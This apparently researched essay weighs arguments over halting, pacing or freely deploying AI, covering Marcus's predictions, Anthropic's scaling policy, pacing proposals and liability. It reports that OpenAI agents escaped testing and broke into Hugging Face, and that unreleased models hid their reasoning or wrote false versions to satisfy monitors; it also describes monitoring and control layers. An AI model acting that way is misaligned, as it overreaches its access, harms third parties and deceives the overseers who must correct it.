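|---|---|---|
| Language models will go on inventing facts | December 2022, and often since | Held |
| GPT-4 will be hard to control, and alignment will stay unsolved | December 2022 | Held |
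| Other software will not be able to rely on GPT-4's output | December 2022 | Arguable for GPT-4, but no longer true of its successors, which operate software tools as agents |
| In 2029, AI will not be able to turn arbitrary written proofs into computer-checkable form | May 2022 | Failing early |
| No artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2025 | Start of 2025 | Held |
| Agents will be far from reliable in 2025, except perhaps in very narrow uses | Start of 2025 | Mostly held, though coding was a large exception |
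| People will remember 2025 as the peak of the AI bubble | For 2026 | Wrong about the date |
| AI will be an issue in the 2026 US midterm elections | For 2026 | Held |

In *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*, Marcus made the two predictions about GPT-4 that held. He also wrote that the model would solve many individual items from earlier tests but still make mistakes in longer and more complex situations.

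In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Some were very safe. The full list, in his *Review of past predictions*, includes predictions that copyright lawsuits would continue and that power consumption would rise. He also predicted that hallucinations and reasoning errors would "continue to haunt" the technology, which could prove wrong only if those problems more or less disappeared.

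Marcus was right about what most agents could do in 2025. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes an agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu. Coding agents had become useful, he notes, but no other kind of work got an equivalent. Some powerful people had predicted much more. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, had promised a digital labour revolution, and Elon Musk had forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which the review *2025 in AI predictions* rates "mostly false".

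His worst prediction was about the speed of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Todd names four sources of progress: larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, more computing time per answer, and better software around the model. All four were still producing gains in October 2026, which is strong evidence against the idea that progress has hit a wall.

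In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus defends the 2022 essay by reading it narrowly. He says he denied only that *pure* scaling would produce AGI, and that the need for newer methods, such as letting models reason for longer, proves his point. That is a fair account of his argument, but most readers would have taken "hitting a wall" to mean that progress was about to slow down. Marcus does admit that he failed to anticipate how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research might work.

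He also wrote that he was "flat out wrong about investors", and in November 2026 he wrote that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He thinks the collapse has now begun, and points out that Nvidia's shares had fallen by 29% in six months. Even if he is right, valuations did not peak until 2026.

#### The bet on 2027

The clearest test still to come is a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes the terms. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if AI cannot do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing legal briefs without inventing cases.

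In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (September 2026), Marcus put the number of the bet's tasks solved so far at "approximately zero". That looks too low. One task is to turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI systems have now done this for some of the longest proofs in mathematics, although the bet requires them to succeed on 20 out of 20 papers. Another task is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. AI agents already write far longer programs, so the dispute is about whether the code is free of bugs.

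Marcus could still win easily, because three of the tasks call for Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help. If AI fails at those three, it can complete at most seven of the ten. A win for Marcus would therefore be weak evidence about whether AI is reliable enough for ordinary work. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance of winning. They also gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of his proposed milestones before 2030, so they expected his longer-range scepticism to prove wrong.

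The mathematics results that OpenAI released in October 2026 are a harder problem for Marcus than the bet. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical uses for the results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use those ideas to do new things. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its method or its failure rate. He thought the system might be a real step towards AGI, or only a clever use of proof-checking software with "no generality whatsoever" outside fields where a computer can verify the answer.

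Even on the second reading, a model that settles open problems does much more than repeat its training data, so "superficial" poorly describes its work in mathematics. Marcus's argument about generality is stronger, because proof-checking software can reject a bad proof before anyone relies on it, but no such program exists for medical advice or news summaries.

The one attempt to score Marcus's claims comprehensively is a dataset by davegoldblatt, which covers 2,218 claims from his posts since 2022. On those that can be checked, he was scored right more often than wrong, especially when he made specific technical criticisms. AI models did the scoring, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the rest of his record. He has been good at predicting which faults would persist, but poor at judging how much models could do despite them. This supports step 4 of the argument better than step 1.

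### Whether a superficial system can be dangerous

The two arguments for waiting seem to conflict, because it is hard to see how shallow, error-prone AI systems could threaten humanity. LeCun drew this conclusion in 2024, when he wrote that somebody should have at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before anyone worries urgently about controlling systems much smarter than people.

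Several critics made a similar charge against the 2023 letter that called for a pause. Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper that the letter cited in support, published a reply within days. They said the letter's fearmongering and hype about imagined "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, thought that the letter exaggerated what the models could do and overlooked the more immediate risk of people relying on them too much. *Things I Read About AI in 2026* (Salvaggio, 2026) still makes the charge, calling 2026 "the year of rogue AI that wasn't".

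They had a point that legislators have limited time and that a company may prefer discussing future superintelligence to discussing its present products. But an exaggerated claim about one danger doesn't mean the others aren't real, and the charge was stronger in 2023 than it is now. People can reasonably object to the word "rogue", but OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face in the year that Salvaggio describes.

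Marcus, who signed the letter, has always thought that unreliable systems can do harm. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would be "a bull in a china shop, reckless and hard to control". *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (Marcus, 2022), published that month, also called existing systems a threat to the fabric of society. In October 2026, *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) listed scams, disinformation and a wave of hacking among the technology's harms. As concern grew that autumn about models getting out of control, he said that self-regulation was not enough (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026).

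His position is consistent because a system's danger depends on what it can do and what it can access, as well as on how well it understands. A chatbot that misreads one request in a thousand gives some bad answers, but an agent with the same error rate that can run commands on a hospital's servers may delete patient records. More capability makes this worse if it leads people to give the agent more access before its error rate has fallen far enough. Shortcut learning also appears in both arguments. A network that reads the hospital's marker and a system that pursues the wrong goal have each learned something that matched what their developers wanted only during training.

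The one real conflict is that Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast of extinction requires that current techniques can lead to superintelligence, while LeCun and Marcus deny that language models alone will get there. Nobody can be confident of both views, but someone who is unsure can take both seriously, and would want limits on how companies use today's models as well as precautions about the next ones. Marcus himself is close to this position. The terms of his bet with Brundage record that he worries about rapid progress unless there is also major progress in aligning AI with human values.

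A subtler version of the objection is that unreliability protects people, because an error-prone system would fail at any long and harmful plan. Suppose a plan has 500 steps, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the plan. The agent would succeed about 0.7% of the time. But if someone runs 1,000 copies that fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99%. The errors would protect people only if somebody noticed the early failures and stopped the remaining copies.

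## The case for building in stages and slowing when needed

The leading laboratories think a developer should build a system, find and fix its failures while they are small, and then build a stronger one, slowing down if the fixes fall behind. They prefer this to waiting for proof that there will be no failures. The approach is known as staged release, or iterative deployment at OpenAI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written its fullest recent defence, in essays from September and November 2026.

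### Why its supporters would build first

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use to mass-produce deceptive writing. It published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, the company's head, argued more generally that a series of gradually stronger systems gives the public and legislators time to see what the technology does and write rules for it, which a sudden jump would not.

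Building in stages assumes that each system resembles the next closely enough for the lessons to carry over. OpenAI accepted this assumption in *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025). It said that it no longer expects human-level AI to arrive in one leap, so it expects to make the next system safe by learning from the current one. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this will work for a superintelligence, because they expect it to hide its faults.

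Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, starts instead from the claim that the size of the danger depends on what developers do. Whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. The objection is fair, because careful development could reduce the risks and still leave them too high.

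Amodei also argues that safety researchers need capable systems to study. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents, or deceive or cheat to any significant extent. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do all these things, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

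The comparison with bacteria goes too far. The CoinRun program was much simpler than any 2023 chatbot, yet it showed researchers how a system can learn the wrong goal. If today's models are a gold mine that researchers can learn from almost endlessly, there is plenty to study without building a stronger one, and Hendrycks's pause would leave those models available. A laboratory could reply that stronger models will fail in new ways, but that would justify building forever, since some future model will always be a better subject.

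Amodei's case against halting therefore depends mostly on his other reasons. He thinks that a halt is not feasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The worry about who builds first applies to companies as well as countries. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as calling its existence "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful laboratories at the front. Amodei expects such a laboratory to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have mentioned it.

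OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's, which is some evidence that rivals copy good practices. But Amodei admits that a leading laboratory also accelerates the field, and Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence along with the race to the top. The strategy makes AI safer only if the good practices reduce the danger by more than the lost time increases it, and nobody has measured either amount.

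### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's written plan for matching its safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since published their own. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, according to the company's list of versions. The account below follows version 3.0 from February 2026 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*), which introduced the current structure.

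Biological weapons are the best example, because Anthropic has been through every step:

1. **Threshold.** The policy describes a dangerous ability in advance. Here it is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, in making and using chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
2. **Test.** Anthropic checks whether a model has the ability. In its post on the new version, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. Passing them does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.
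3. **Safeguard.** The threshold calls for a set of protections named ASL-3. They include programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, restricted access, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and measures against theft of the weights.
4. **Decision.** Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed the line, so it acted as if they had. It switched on the protections in May 2025 and kept the models on sale.

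The framework worked here in that it made a company build safeguards it might otherwise have put off. The weak step was the test, because a rule of the form "if a model can do X, then add protection Y" is only as good as the company's ability to tell whether the model can do X.

A later threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 sets it at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The two figures may use different baselines, so METR's finding does not prove that a model has crossed the threshold, but it is close enough that the required response is now a practical question.

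For that threshold, Anthropic promises to keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, to assess its models' alignment systematically, and to publish a report with outside review. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which each developer should make a strong argument that its model would not make any user, even a team backed by a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, that its own staff could not misuse the model to cause one, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard on its own, and version 3.0 would not oblige it to stop if it failed to make the argument.

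### What happened to the promise to stop

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy sounded much firmer. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels".

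Williams and Freund trace an exception that appeared in both versions. The first policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended this to any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 then removed the promise to pause. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead, whereas it used to start from strict ones that it might relax if others were lax. Version 3.0 did not weaken any protection already in place.

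Anthropic's main reason is that one company cannot make the world safe by pausing. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The old policy also gave it a motive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause. Some of the protections it expected to need may also be impossible for a single company to achieve. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

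Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but that it was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post replied that the change was massive, because the old policy had been presented as unconditional. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

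They may be right about the choice Anthropic faced in 2026, but the episode is strong evidence against relying on promises to stop. Anthropic had invented the framework and staked its reputation on safety, yet it withdrew its commitment before ever having to stop, for a reason that applies equally to every other laboratory.

### From stopping to pacing

During 2026 the debate moved from stopping at a threshold to pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says he changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up AI development and because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

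These are the main measures that employees, companies and governments have proposed or adopted:

| Measure | What it involves | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Employee letter, July 2026 | US support for international work on ways to pace automated AI development | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts with roughly an employee's access to a laboratory | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise |
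| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve its successors | Nobody at that length; Anthropic has promised 14 days |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits and oversight by the board | Six companies, but not in law |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Nobody on paper |
| Laws in California and New York | Published plans for managing catastrophic risk | The developers they cover |

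More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They addressed it to the US government because no single employer can pace a whole industry. An agreement among employers could also run into competition law. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support, although Altman thinks OpenAI can start on safety before it gets an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

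Not every company wants to coordinate. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis broadly backed Amodei, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia thought each company should set its own pace. Altman said pacing would be well worth the significant costs of safety cases and monitoring.

All these companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord sets out four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A company monitors its models during training and use, a second internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks again, and a committee of the board oversees all three. None of the layers limits how fast a company may train. President Trump called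 the accord "morally binding", and Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The government's access to models before release is officially voluntary, and the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the United States now has licensing in practice. Of the checks listed, this comes closest to being binding, but it applies at release, after a company has built a model and perhaps used it internally.

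Amodei wants legislation to close that gap. His June 2026 paper, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aircraft and called for mandatory testing, with government power to block a release. By November he wanted governments to be able to block training and internal deployment as well. He also proposed the waiting period, to stop a new model from immediately speeding up work on the next.

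#### How much time a waiting period buys

Anthropic's waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop. He first likened Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day waiting period.

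Two estimates suggest that even a wait of 60 to 90 days would achieve little by itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calculates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

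Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's figures, even if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so they do not confirm each other, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are.

A delay can be worthwhile even if it barely changes when superintelligence arrives. Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. But The Straits Times reports that the company moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those issues had gone unfixed while the company was moving at its usual speed.

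### Who judges the laboratories

Anthropic sets its own safety goals, grades its progress and decides what to leave out of its public risk reports. Williams and Freund describe this as the company "grading its own homework". One goal was to find jailbreaks in its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reports that it reached this goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with five months of outsiders' findings. The claim may well be true, and a published goal with a date is better than a vague assurance, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

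Embedded evaluators would be a real improvement because, with offices, badges and company laptops, they could see how a laboratory trains its models as well as test the finished product. In Amodei's September plan, they would check whether the laboratory keeps its promises, report incidents and help assess alignment. They could tell the public about a broken promise but could not make the laboratory stop.

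Outside scrutiny matters because internal warnings may have little effect. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Commercial pressure also makes the companies' own statements hard to judge. Anthropic went public in the same month that Amodei called for speed limits. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics had already read the company's earlier warnings as business strategy. A company with a financial motive can still be right, so its statements are worth checking independently.

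### Models that companies build but do not release

Staged release assumes that companies eventually release what they build, which was in doubt by late 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

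An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

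Mills's sources are anonymous, and her report does not establish how many employees share the fear or how the models failed. Still, the number of people describing the same problem is substantial evidence that it exists, and neither company denied it in its statement.

Supporters of staged development can fairly say that their approach worked, since the laboratories found a danger before the public was exposed to it and held the models back. But withholding the models also removes part of their original argument. Legislators and the public cannot adapt to systems they have never seen, and a developer cannot learn from the mistakes a model makes among millions of users if only its own staff use it. The company can also keep using the model for AI research, the use that Amodei fears could accelerate out of control. Some insiders favour keeping future frontier models in-house permanently. If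 the laboratories did that and continued to train stronger ones, they would still be building in stages, but almost nobody outside could learn from each stage before the next.

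## The case for deploying now and handling harm through ordinary institutions

Some people would let companies build and sell AI, and would deal with the harm as governments deal with harm from cars, drugs and software, using courts, regulators and better defences. They think it is a mistake to control how quickly companies make models more capable, as a halt or pacing would.

People who hold this position disagree about how much regulation AI needs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who thought the 2023 letter exaggerated what the models could do, want plenty of regulation, focused on how people use AI. Others, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, think the existing incentives are enough.

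### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that it will transform the economy over decades. The essay also counts electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to change how they work. A breakthrough speeds up only the first step. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity figures, because factories gained little until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024, when 40% of US adults used it but workers used it for at most 3.5% of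 working hours.

That figure is old, but the journalist Derek Thompson still found that economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5% in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss his essay in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Thompson agrees with them about jobs but not about safety.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. But they think people and organisations, more than capabilities, will set the pace of change. They also take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, though expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced in their first test.

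The argument about slow adoption works well for hospitals and law firms but is much weaker for AI laboratories, whose staff can start using a new model as soon as it exists. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which suggests that staff do use new models this quickly. Criminals are another exception because, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit, an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adapt.

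### Why they accept unreliability but reject a halt

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the argument that present systems are unreliable. They describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which a system can perform a task long before it does so dependably enough for real use. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to close that gap. They also cite the health software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that a doctor had already found.

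Narayanan and Kapoor think the failures that critics cite as reasons to hold AI back also limit its use, because organisations don't give important work to a system that keeps failing at smaller jobs. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory.

This argument assumes that organisations test systems properly, but they don't always. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. The argument also assumes that people decide what a system can reach, but nobody gave OpenAI's agents permission to enter Hugging Face.

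Opponents of restricting development argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. They also argue that if only a few companies had powerful models, a flaw in one could affect every product built on it, and only those companies' researchers would have the access that safety work needs. They add that developers are badly placed to prevent misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email can't detect whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud, but an email filter or a bank may be able to stop the fraud later.

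These points are strongest against rules that reserve powerful AI for a few approved companies. A worldwide halt would stop those companies too, so it wouldn't widen their lead, but it would be even harder to enforce.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to limiting people's freedom over a danger that reasonable people doubt. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't favour carrying on as usual, because the asteroid stayed on the same course while astronomers measured it, whereas companies keep making AI more capable while researchers study the risk.

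In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan described testing before deployment as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They reserve their strongest objections for "extraordinary" interventions, which act on predicted harm, burden companies that haven't caused any harm, or bypass the usual lawmaking process. A halt would do the first two even if a legislature approved it.

### The case against any slowdown

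Other opponents would object even to a mild slowdown, because it delays benefits. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in his 2023 book *The Conservative Futurist* that excessive caution and regulation since the 1970s have deprived Americans of a great deal of progress, for instance in nuclear power. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar complaint about resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

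But the benefits lost depend on what slows down. Hendrycks's pause would leave today's models on sale, so society would lose only the benefits that more capable general models would have added. Nobody knows how large those benefits would be, and they could include cures for serious diseases.

People who don't think AI is a normal technology can also worry about rivals. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's inference that AI is normal because its effects are gradual. It still opposes slowing down, because the West would hold back its defences while its adversaries improved their attacks. This is a strong objection to one country slowing down alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that its rivals also keep.

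*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Safety rules can favor incumbents even when the rules' supporters are sincere, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over far more sales than a small one can.

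Sacks's main example is a proposed rule for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objection that this threshold is about a hundredth of what leading models use and so would burden smaller developers. Aguirre's 2025 estimate of the computation used to train a leading model would put the threshold much closer to the frontier.

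The cost of such a run also gives some idea of who would be affected. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. A developer who can pay that isn't tiny, but a long audit could still be a serious expense. This is a good reason to set the threshold carefully or charge smaller firms less, but not to exempt the largest laboratories.

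Sacks also disputes that there is much to fear. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I think this is becoming a panic." Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026) reports that he suggested the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which set off the September debate, was "orchestrated". Even if he were right about the resignation, that would be little evidence about whether the models are dangerous.

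Mark Zuckerberg and Huang opposed the September call for a coordinated slowdown, arguing that companies already have reasons to be careful. Huamani quotes Zuckerberg as saying that they face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, and Huang as saying that "we don't need any new laws". Huang overlooks harm to outsiders when he appeals to the market. A company loses business when its customers are unhappy, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hadn't bought anything that failed. Zuckerberg's argument is better because the law can make a company pay for harm to strangers.

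### How control after the fact works

The Air Canada case is a simple example of liability. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline didn't accept claims after travel, and it refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal rejected what it took to be Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

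The tribunal could decide the case without knowing how the chatbot worked or whether it understood anything, because Moffatt had a screenshot, his loss was a sum of money, and he knew whom to blame. Most people wouldn't go to a tribunal over such a small amount, though, so a company might find it cheaper to pay the occasional claim than to fix the chatbot.

Regulators can act on behalf of people who would never sue. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and came to lead the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after losing its licence, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results. Three companies are too few to prove that, but the threat of losing a licence gave companies a reason to be careful. Car crashes are also easier for regulators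 to see than many other harms from AI.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Makers must tell users how accurate their systems are. The article sets no minimum level of accuracy, robustness or security, so much depends on the technical standards that go with it.

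The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. Companies will therefore have deployed these systems for years before the duty applies, which is a serious weakness in a policy of deploying now and relying on regulators.

Regulators also need to hear about failures. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to report them, because the public AI Incident Database relies on news coverage and so misses failures that journalists don't cover. The AI Act requires some reporting, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important gaps in the requirements. It warns that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face could go unreported, and mentions two others, from May and June 2026, that became public only later.

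#### California's suit against OpenAI

California's response to the Hugging Face attack is the biggest test so far of whether existing law can control a leading laboratory. The state announced an investigation in August 2026 and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued on 16 November.

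In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says that OpenAI removed safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give full details.

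California's suit against OpenAI relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which are things that endanger or interfere with the community at large. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

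A court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. If Bonta wins, he will have shown that a state can restrain a developer without a special AI law and without waiting for a disaster. But the suit came about four months after the attack, and the court may take years to rule. The more dangerous swarm that Amodei fears could appear before then.

The case also counts against one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main assumptions, that the risks come mostly from deploying AI rather than developing it. OpenAI was testing these experimental models, so a rule covering only products on sale would not have applied to them.

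### What liability cannot deter

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. Suppose a safeguard costs $40 million and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a company liable for all the damage should buy the safeguard.

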